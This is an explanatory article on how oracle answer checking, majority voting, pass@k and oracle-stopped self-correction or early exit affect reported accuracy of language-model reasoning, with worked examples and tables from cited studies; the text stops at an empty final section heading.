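# Oracle Answer Checking and Majority Voting in Language-Model Reasoning

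## What are the two signals, and what does each one measure?

Oracle answer checking and majority voting are two ways of choosing one answer when a language model has attempted the same problem several times. An oracle compares an answer with the known correct one and is never wrong. A majority vote uses no answer key and returns the final answer that the model reached most often. Researchers use both when they test models on mathematics, programming and other problems with definite answers, and the two can produce very different scores from the same attempts. Only majority voting can be used on a problem whose answer nobody knows yet, so it matters which method produced a published score.

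### How one model produces several answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called the temperature, T, governs how much chance enters the draw:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / Σ exp(score / T), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

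A low temperature T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high T spreads it out, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains. At T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged. At T = 0, it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so repeated attempts are identical except for differences caused by randomness in the computing system.

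When a model samples at a positive temperature, one different token early on can change the rest of the solution. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

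Raising the temperature (T) makes a model's answers more varied but can make them less reliable. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models. On nearly every question, the model either was right at temperature zero and became less reliable as T rose, or was wrong at zero, improved up to a single best temperature and then declined. The second group contains the questions on which sampling can recover a correct answer. The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, for one model with 679 million parameters.

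Users of some commercial models can no longer change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists it among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and Kimi's documentation lists it as fixed on a model with a thinking mode. Repeated sampling does not require this control, though. Repeated calls still differ at a temperature of 1, which is the only value a GPT-5 model accepts, according to an error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

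Revision also produces several answers, but the model reads its earlier answer before writing a new one, whereas independent samples all start from the problem alone. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop in which the model answers, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the original question again with the feedback in view. Each further round takes two more calls to the model. Because later answers depend on earlier ones, a revision can make a wrong answer right (a rescue) or a right answer wrong (a regression). Independent samples cannot regress, because none of them revises an earlier answer.

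### From written reasoning to a final answer

Models usually work through a problem in writing, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and give the answer near the end. Both the oracle and the vote use only the final answer, so software must first extract it. Wang and colleagues showed the model worked examples that ended with the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after that phrase. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a more flexible routine, which takes the model's last boxed expression or, if there is no box, falls back on "The answer is" or a trailing number. It also treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

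Recognizing equivalent answers matters for a vote too. If 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers, the correct samples are split between them, and a wrong answer can get more votes than either. Some evaluations use another model to match answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses one prompt to have GPT-5.2 extract the final answer and another to have it decide whether that answer is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. A real answer check can therefore make mistakes that an ideal oracle would not, and the answer key can also contain errors. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) attribute one model's failure to reach 100% coverage on a set of school problems to a wrong entry in the key.

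Sometimes there is no answer to extract. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records such cases separately from wrong answers but counts both as incorrect. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports a rate of missing answers below 0.1% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. On the harder MATH set, most extraction failures came from models that never boxed a final answer, and few came from parser errors. A vote can exclude samples without an answer, as Cheng (2026) does in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*.

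### Accuracy, votes and coverage

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of problems that the model answers correctly in one attempt. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage can be much higher than single-sample accuracy because a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then k independent attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues show a programming problem on which their model succeeded with probability 0.005. A hundred independent attempts at that problem would include a working program about 39% of the time.

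The majority vote groups the same k samples by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. It is strictly a plurality vote, since the winning answer may have less than half of the samples. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency, a replacement for greedy decoding. They reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to the solution did no better, at 74.1%.

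As samples accumulate, the vote converges to the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give to that problem. The vote does not measure whether that answer is correct. Majority voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is harder to apply to programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. Wang and colleagues limit the method to fixed answer sets unless there is a way to measure agreement between longer texts.

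Coverage became a standard measure through its use on programming problems. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues ran k generated programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which are small test runs with known correct results. This is a better test than comparing each program word by word with a reference solution, since many different programs do the same job. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used the measure to evaluate Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on 164 hand-written problems, and improved how it is estimated.

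Their difficulty was noise. If a tester draws exactly k samples per problem and looks for a success, luck moves the result a good deal. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number N (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and asked what share of all possible subsets of size k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), averaged over all problems.

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of N, and C(N − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k wrong ones. If 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5, there are 252 ways to pick five samples and 21 ways to pick five wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

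Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator equals 1 − (1 − p)^k on average, and that putting the observed success rate directly into that formula gives a biased estimate. With an observed rate of 0.3, the direct calculation gives 1 − 0.7^5, about 0.832. This method comes out too low because it amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same wrong sample can turn up twice in a set of five.

Vote accuracy can be computed the same way. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) averages it over all subsets of size k from ten samples. If the correct answer ties for first place, it scores one point divided by the number of tied answers. Coverage and vote accuracy are then computed from the same samples, so any difference between them comes from how the final answer is selected.

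### Five problems, ten samples each

The table shows five invented problems with ten samples for each. The third column lists the final answers and the number of samples that gave each one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Final answers in ten samples | Correct samples | Vote returns | Any sample correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 (9), 14 (1) | 9 | 12, right | yes |
| B | 25 | 25 (4), 40 (3), 20 (2), 35 (1) | 4 | 25, right | yes |
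| C | 7 | 9 (6), 7 (3), 8 (1) | 3 | 9, wrong | yes |
| D | 18 | 24 (5), 16 (3), 30 (1), 18 (1) | 1 | 24, wrong | yes |
| E | 6 | 5 (8), 3 (2) | 0 | 5, wrong | no |
| **Score** | | | **17 of 50: 34%** | **2 of 5: 40%** | **4 of 5: 80%** |

Single-sample accuracy is 34%, vote accuracy is 40% and coverage is 80%, all computed from the same samples. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the answers selected from those samples, so the gap for the vote is 40 percentage points.

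On problem B, only four of the ten samples are correct, but the errors scatter, so voting always picks the correct answer, while a single sample has a 40% chance of being right. On problem C, a single sample has a 30% chance, but voting always fails because the errors agree with each other. Losses like this partly cancel the gains, which is why voting improves the overall score only slightly here. Coverage has no such losses because it needs only one correct sample. It counts problem D as solved even though nothing in the ten answers marks 18 out as better than 30. No selection method can solve problem E, because none of its samples is correct. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that, with unlimited samples, coverage levels off at the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

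The coverage score depends on k. With k = 5 instead of 10, estimated coverage on these same fifty samples is 67.9%.

Real measurements follow the same pattern. Cheng tested a model that generates text by gradually removing noise from a whole answer at once, drawing eight samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH500. Single-sample accuracy was 32.4%, vote accuracy 38.8% and coverage 53.8%, a selection gap of 15 points. With two samples, coverage was 40.2%, but vote accuracy was still 32.4%, the same as for a single sample. This is because two samples either agree or tie, and breaking a tie at random is equivalent to drawing just one sample.

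Other signals lie between the oracle and the vote. A checker is a test that a real system can run on an answer, such as a set of unit tests or a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof). A learned judge is a model that scores or compares answers without access to the correct answer. The usual example is a reward model, which is trained to give good answers high scores. Either can accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive.

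### Three uses of the truth

Every score in the table, including the one for majority voting, depends on knowing the correct answers. A measurement is fair when those answers are used only to score the system's finished answer. Using them to choose among several answers or to decide when the model should stop helps the system and can inflate its score.

In scoring, the system returns its answer before that answer is compared with the correct label, and the comparison can't change it. Cheng states explicitly that the labels are used to score the answer the vote selected, not to select it. A deployed system could have returned the same answers without the labels, so 38.8% is the accuracy a user would get on problems of this kind.

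Reading pass@k as the performance of a system assumes that the system can choose a correct sample whenever there is one. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k samples, "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". In their results, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability per token was chosen, and 77.5% when the benchmark's tests were used to choose. The last figure fairly measures how often the hundred samples included a correct solution. It would be the accuracy of a usable system only if the user had those tests too. That may be nearly true for a programmer with a thorough test suite, but Chen and colleagues point out that a tool that completes code as someone types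 has no tests to run.

Oracle stopping ends sampling or revision as soon as the oracle marks an answer correct. It is harder to notice because the oracle doesn't appear to choose among answers. Suppose a system works through the ten samples for each problem in the table and stops at the first correct answer. It will get four of the five problems right, which is the coverage score of 80%, but a reader who knows only that the system "tried up to ten times" might think it achieved this score without help. In a revision loop, the answers are no longer independent, so the formula for k attempts does not apply, but the final score still includes every problem on which a correct answer appeared in any permitted round. Stopping also prevents regressions, since the model never revises a correct answer. Huang and colleagues used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without such outside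 information, where the model itself must judge whether to keep its answer.

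## What does an oracle add when it decides when revision stops?

A revision loop with oracle stopping has four steps:

1. The model answers the problem.
2. Software compares the answer with the key.
3. If they match, the loop ends and the system reports that answer.
4. If they differ, the model reviews its answer and writes a new one. The loop then goes back to step 2, until it reaches a fixed limit on rounds.

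Intrinsic self-correction leaves out steps 2 and 3. The model reviews every answer, including the correct ones, and the system reports the model's final answer.

Checking each answer against the key prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. It also lets the model infer that its last answer was wrong whenever it is asked to revise, because the system returns only wrong answers. The check also determines which answer the system reports, because the loop ends at the first correct one.

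Oracle stopping can help the model even if nobody tells it that its answer is wrong. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) used the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which assumes that there are problems. This is always true under oracle stopping, because the model is asked to revise only wrong answers. Without an oracle, the model also gets the prompt after a right answer, when a change can only do harm.

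An oracle that only chose which answer to report would produce the whole gain in score. Suppose the model kept revising its answer to every problem up to the limit, and the oracle then picked a right answer from any round that had one. The score would be the same as with oracle stopping, provided the model revised wrong answers in the same way. Stopping early saves calls to the model, but the score measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one round gives a right answer.

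### Rescues, regressions and where accuracy settles

Let a be the share of problems with a right answer before a round of revision. Let q be the chance that the revision rescues a wrong answer, and r the chance that it spoils a right one. Without an oracle, the right answers after the round are the old ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

new a = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q

Over many rounds, accuracy settles where losses equal gains. At that point a × r = (1 − a) × q, so a = q/(q + r). This level does not depend on the starting accuracy, so revision helps a model that starts below it and harms one that starts above it.

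With oracle stopping the reviser never sees a right answer, so r drops out too:

new a = a + (1 − a)q

When an oracle stops revision as soon as an answer is correct, accuracy cannot fall, however often the model would otherwise have changed right answers to wrong ones. If a is the initial accuracy and q is the chance that a round of revision corrects a wrong answer, the share of problems still wrong after t rounds is (1 − a)(1 − q)^t, which shrinks toward zero for any q above zero.

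Take a model with a = 0.70, q = 0.20 and r = 0.10.

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy with oracle stopping | Accuracy without an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 67.2% |

Both columns describe the same reviser. In its first round, it fixes 6 wrong answers per 100 problems and spoils 7 right ones. The oracle prevents those 7 losses by stopping revision once an answer is correct, while keeping the 6 fixes. Without the oracle, accuracy falls toward q/(q + r), or 66.7%. Someone who saw only the 90% accuracy with the oracle would think the model was good at correcting itself, even though its revisions alone make the answers slightly worse.

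Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations, calling 1 − r the "confidence level" and q the "critique score". They estimated both rates from one round of revision and used them to predict the next rounds. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones over five rounds, on eight models and eight datasets. They also set the starting accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, to values from 0% to 100% by giving it right or wrong first answers. Accuracy converged to the same level each time, as the formula predicts. When they simulated an oracle by counting a problem as solved from its first right answer onward, accuracy rose past that level toward 100%.

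Yang and colleagues note that repeated sampling scored by coverage is a special case of the oracle formula. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and a revision is no better than a fresh attempt. Then a and q both equal p, and the chance of at least one right answer after t rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^(t + 1), which is the coverage formula for t + 1 independent samples. An oracle-stopped score can therefore rise steadily even if reading its earlier answer doesn't help the model.

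Treating q and r as constant is a simplification. Under oracle stopping, the problems that are easy to fix leave the loop first, so the remaining ones are harder. Suppose that half of the wrong answers in the example have a 40% chance of rescue per round and the other half have none. The average q in the first round is still 0.20, and accuracy rises to 76% as before. But after five rounds accuracy reaches 83.8% instead of 90.2%, and it can never pass 85%. Yang and colleagues found the two rates nearly constant across rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so the effect may be small over a few rounds. It matters more for any claim that accuracy would reach 100% with enough rounds.

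### The same models with and without the key

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared oracle stopping with intrinsic self-correction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using temperature 1 and at most two rounds of revision. They tested both methods on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here without any documents to consult). GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions, all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions and 100 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4 answered 200 random questions from each of the first two sets and the same 100 from HotpotQA.

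| Model and test | First answer | Oracle stopping, up to two rounds | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell without it. Some of the differences are small, such as GPT-4's gain of 4 questions out of 200 on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's loss of one question on HotpotQA. The GPT-3.5 results on the two larger sets are more reliable.

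The accounting fits the GSM8K results for GPT-3.5 well. Two rounds with the oracle cut the share of wrong answers from 24.1% to 15.7%. If q, the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer, was the same in both rounds, it was about 0.19. The first round without the oracle lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%, which then implies that r, the chance that a round spoils a right answer, was about 0.07. At those rates, a second round without the oracle should lower accuracy to 74.5%, and the measured figure is 74.7%. The model was more than twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still fell because the model started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

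The two conditions can differ widely, as they do on CommonSenseQA, where a single round without the oracle lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The same calculation puts q at about 0.35 and r at about 0.61, which means that the model corrected about 35% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 61% of its right ones when asked to find problems with them. Constant rates fit less well here, since they predict 36.4% after the second round and the model scored 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so a request to find problems pushes the model toward another option. The oracle prevents this loss because it stops revision when the answer is right.

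The prompt's leading wording does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 without an oracle on three prompts, including one that told the model to assume its answer could be either correct or incorrect. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0% for GPT-4-Turbo, depending on the prompt, and from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% for Llama 2. The model version also matters. Huang and colleagues avoided an earlier release of GPT-3.5 because it almost always judged its first answer correct. For such a model, q and r are near zero, so revision changes little with or without an oracle.

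These models are old, and newer ones may revise better, a question for the next section. But the comparison between the two conditions does not depend on the model's age. Huang and colleagues observe that preventing regressions is the key to successful self-correction, so the oracle condition removes the hardest part of the task.

### RCI and Reflexion

Huang and colleagues used oracle stopping because they were reproducing two earlier methods that had reported large gains from revision, RCI and Reflexion.

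Kim and colleagues introduced RCI, short for "recursively criticizes and improves". In their reasoning experiments, GPT-3.5 answered at temperature 0, then criticized its answer and revised it, for at most two loops. The loop ended as soon as the output matched the correct answer. Accuracy rose on all eight tests, for example from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K. In an appendix that reports results without using the correct answers, GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.83%, and the revised answers scored below the first answers on seven of the eight tests. The exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 48.42% to 48.81%.

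Kim and colleagues described the stopping rule in their main text and warned that, without it, the model tends to criticize correct answers. But their abstract mentions only "external feedback", which a reader could take to mean feedback available to a working system. Secondhand accounts also differ from the original results. Huang and colleagues credit RCI with a gain of around 15% on CommonSenseQA, whereas Kim and colleagues list a rise from 64.56% to 68.11% with labels and a fall to 46.06% without them.

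The RCI work mainly studied an agent that operates web pages. The agent rewrote an action, up to three times, until it was in a form the computer could execute, and this stopping rule needs no answer key. The criticism of oracle stopping therefore applies to the reasoning results, not to the web agent.

In Reflexion, a method Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, a model reflects on failed attempts before trying again. Kim and colleagues cite it among the earlier works they followed in using the correct label, and Huang and colleagues also say it relied on labels. The HotpotQA rows in the table above use its prompt and its 100 questions. On those questions, GPT-4 gained 10 points with the labels and lost 6 without them.

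### Random guessing under the same rule

Replacing the model's revisions with random guesses can show how much of the gain from oracle-stopped revision comes from the reviser. Huang and colleagues did this on CommonSenseQA in an earlier version of their paper, keeping the oracle. The model gave only the first answer to each question. If it was wrong, they picked one of the remaining options at random and again used the answer key to decide whether to stop.

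A wrong first answer leaves four options, so the first guess is right one time in four. The next guess has three options to choose from, then two, then one. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, the expected accuracy is:

- after one round, 75.8 + 24.2/4 = 81.85%
- after two rounds, 81.85 + 18.15/3 = 87.9%
- after three rounds, 87.9 + 12.1/2 = 93.95%
- after four rounds, 93.95 + 6.05/1 = 100%

For GPT-4, which starts at 82.0%, the same steps give 86.5%, 91.0%, 95.5% and 100%. The calculations for both models match the published results, which are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4 after two rounds, and 100% after four. The paper's formula for the next accuracy, x + (1 − x)/(5 − k), appears to be off by one index. Here x is the accuracy in round k, and the first answer is round 0. The formula would therefore divide by 5 at the first revision, as if the option already ruled out were still available,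 and GPT-3.5 would reach only 85.5% after two rounds and 95.2% after four.

GPT-3.5's own revisions reached 89.7% in two rounds, less than two points above guessing. GPT-4's reached 85.5%, well below guessing. A likely reason is that the guesser never repeats a rejected option, whereas a model can stick to its answer. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did so more often than GPT-3.5. Sticking to an answer wastes a round if an oracle has already rejected it, but without an oracle it keeps the model from changing correct answers.

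Oracle stopping can reverse the ranking of two models, because a method that changes its answers readily does well under an oracle whether or not the changes are sensible. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with the oracle and GPT-4 scored 85.5%. Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 scored 41.8% and GPT-4 scored 80.0%. GPT-4 answered only a sample of 200 questions, but sampling error can't explain a 38-point gap.

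Guessing works this well only because there are five options. Huang and colleagues note that GSM8K has no equivalent baseline because the answer could be any number. A gain of 8 points there requires the model to produce right answers that it did not give at first, though the loop still relies on the answer key to recognize them.

### Cutting a long chain of reasoning at the right moment

Current reasoning models often reconsider their conclusions during a long chain of thought, so rescues and regressions can happen within a single response. An experimenter can stop the chain at any point by inserting the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, which forces the model to answer from what it has written so far. Trying many stopping points and keeping one that gives the right answer is also oracle stopping, usually called oracle early exit.

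*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used an answer key to decide, at the end of every sentence, whether Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, should stop reasoning. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 86.0% to 94.4%, and the model used 54% fewer thinking tokens. The paper also introduces a rule that needs no answer key. At the end of each sentence, the rule compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker with that of the most likely other token, and stops the chain when the two are close enough. The table gives the model's accuracy under all three conditions. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, with thirty problems in each year's set.

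| Test | Full chain | Oracle early exit | Rule without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| MATH500 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.2% | 93.3% | 62.8% |

Using the oracle to decide when to stop raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 17 points, while the usable rule lowered it by 13. The rule did better on five other models, where it cut thinking tokens by 8% to 30% and changed average accuracy over six tests by between −1.7 and +0.3 points. The rule can therefore reduce computation with little loss of accuracy, but it did not produce the large accuracy gain that the oracle experiment suggested was possible.

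Song and colleagues interpret the oracle result as evidence of overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer, continues, and replaces it with a wrong one. This happens in one of their examples, where the model works out that an expression can take 4 distinct values, then starts checking something else and answers 14. But an oracle that tests every sentence will also pick up right answers for other reasons.

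An oracle that decides when to stop can raise accuracy partly because some chains never finish. *Settle* (2026) applies a stricter rule in hindsight, cutting each chain at the first point where the forced answer is correct and stays correct. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4% with an 8,000-token limit, but only from 94.0% to 95.4% with a 16,000-token limit. Chains that meet this rule keep the right answer to the end, so overthinking can't explain the larger gain. Most of it probably comes from chains that ran out of tokens before stating an answer they had already reached. At the higher limit, the rule still cut the average chain from 4,809 tokens to 2,065.

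Luck is another reason. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers at each of a set of randomly chosen exit points. Accuracy generally rose along the chain but dropped between some points. These drops were on average 1.17 percentage points larger than expected from random sampling variation alone, so some right answers do get lost, but the effect is modest. In a close reading of 40 chains, about 40% of the reversals they examined in the most unstable chains left the model's written answer unchanged. In such cases, an oracle that picks the "right" exit is partly selecting for lucky samples.

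The number of possible answers matters here, as it did for random guessing. On a yes-or-no question, a model that changes its answer even once must have been right at some point. The factuality tests Nguyen and colleagues used include 4,507 yes-or-no questions, and their largest oracle gain, from 54.0% to 73.0%, came on those tests. It is hard to tell how much of that gain reflects knowledge the model had and then abandoned while revising.

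Nguyen and colleagues also compared oracle early exit with ten stopping methods that a real system could use, and with a combination of them. They tested five models in three areas: mathematics and science, programming, and factuality. The oracle forced an answer at twelve lengths, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and chose the shortest length that gave a correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised accuracy in mathematics and science from the full chain's 82.4% to 89.4%. The best usable method only matched the full chain. Across the fifteen pairings of model and area, the oracle gained between 2.8 and 19.0 points over the full chain, while no usable method gained more than 2.5 points.

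Usable methods fall short partly because they can stop too soon, which an oracle never does. Nguyen and colleagues found that stopping too soon was the main cause of failure for most of the methods on the two models they examined. Song and colleagues' rule had the opposite problem on AIME: in 14 of the 16 cases where it failed and the oracle succeeded, it did not stop before the oracle did. The risk of continuing also varies with the task. For gpt-oss-20b, once one method had stopped at a right answer, later exits on the same chain were wrong 1.4% of the time on GSM8K but 13.3% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A good stopping rule would have to account for the type of problem, which an oracle doesn't need to do because it has access to the correct answer.

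### Oracle results as upper bounds

Researchers who use an oracle often reply that they are measuring an upper bound, which is legitimate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls its oracle "not an implementable stopping rule" and uses it to measure how much text models write after reaching the right answer. The oracle shortens only responses that were already correct, so it can't inflate accuracy. On CogniLoad, one of four reasoning tests, perfect stopping would have improved efficiency by a median factor of about 1.30. On the other three, including GSM8K, the factor was 1.00, so researchers can tell without building a stopping rule that it would save almost nothing on those tests.

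*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) makes a similar separation for a model that searches for documents over several rounds before it answers. One oracle takes the earliest correct answer on any question, which gives the highest accuracy that stopping could achieve. A second stops early only on questions the system already gets right, which holds accuracy fixed and counts the searches the system could have skipped. The paper states that neither can be deployed and that they are meant to show whether a learned stopping rule could help.

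A low upper bound shows that revision cannot do well under any stopping rule, because no rule can beat the oracle on the same answers. A high upper bound is much weaker evidence that revision works. Even random guessing on CommonSenseQA has an upper bound of 100% after four rounds, and no one could build a useful system from it. The bound also depends on how many times the oracle can check the answer. Song and colleagues tested an exit at every sentence, and Nguyen and colleagues tested twelve exits. Adding exits can only raise the oracle's score, even though the model stays the same. A fair comparison would give the oracle the same number of checks on answers from a simpler source, such as independent samples or random guesses, and credit revision only with the difference in score.

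Huang and colleagues accept that an oracle can represent a perfect verifier, which is realistic for some programming tasks because the system can run unit tests on the code. They also accept that an oracle makes sense when a user already knows the answer and wants to see how to derive it. Even then, a correct answer doesn't guarantee a complete derivation. Nguyen and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning behind correct answers, and chains cut short by a stopping method scored lower than full chains in 63 of 64 comparisons.

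## Does revision help when no oracle stops it, and does it beat voting at the same cost?

Without an oracle, revision can still raise accuracy, mainly on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one. On other problems, models often spoil about as many right answers as they correct wrong ones, or change very little. Each revision also takes extra model calls, which a system could instead use to sample more answers and take a majority vote. With the same compute, voting usually does as well as revision or better.

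### Gains and losses without the answer key

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that unaided revision lowered accuracy on every test they tried. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results on CorrectBench, a benchmark for self-correction methods. The study applied 11 methods to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on questions about commonsense, mathematics and programming. Four of the methods use no outside information. Two of these, RCI and Reflexion (here without its tools), appeared in the previous section. The other two are Self-Refine, in which the model critiques its answer and rewrites it, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its answer, answers them separately and then writes a final version.

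The table shows the average change from the first answer, in percentage points. AQUA is a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and HumanEval is the set of programming problems first used to test Codex.

| Test | First answer | RCI | Chain-of-Verification | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −11.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 | −16.1 |
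| GPQA | 18.6% | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −18.8 |
| AQUA | 61.2% | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 |
| MATH | 75.1% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| HumanEval | 72.7% | −5.3 | +4.3 | not tested | not tested |

The large gains on GPQA are hard to trust. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so a starting accuracy of 18.6% suggests that many first answers failed because of their format. A second pass could fix those answers without improving the reasoning. The scoring also has errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answers 5 for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 5 = 9, but the answer is marked wrong.

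The gains also required more tokens. On 150 MATH problems, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% but used 2,019 tokens per problem instead of 791. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary step-by-step prompting used 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5%. But the extra tokens would have been enough for one or two more samples, and the published tables don't include a majority vote for comparison.

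As the formula in the previous section implies, the gain also depends on the starting accuracy. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers under Chain-of-Verification. On AQUA, it corrected 36% of its wrong answers and made 8% of its right ones wrong. Because 81.3% of its first answers were already right, revision at those rates would add only about 0.2 points. On GPQA, where only 32.3% of its first answers were right, almost the same rates would add about 19 points.

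Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which a model can judge its own work. One was SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large. Across five models, it removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

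Revision was much less effective on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model also wrote a critique of its answer before revising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Within BBEH, revision helped more on the tasks that two other models rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

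Revision can raise a model's score even if the model can't recognize its mistakes. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% after revision. It abandoned 63% of its right answers and fixed only 17% of its wrong ones, but its score rose because it had many more wrong answers to begin with.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting. Voting might do badly on SAT because one formula can have many valid assignments, so correct samples need not match. Revision has an advantage there, though a short program could check the assignments more reliably than the model.

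Some reported gains from revision come from a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues reexamined Self-Refine's result on CommonGen-Hard, a task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts. The original study reported that revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt explained the requirements better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

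### Longer chains and more revisions

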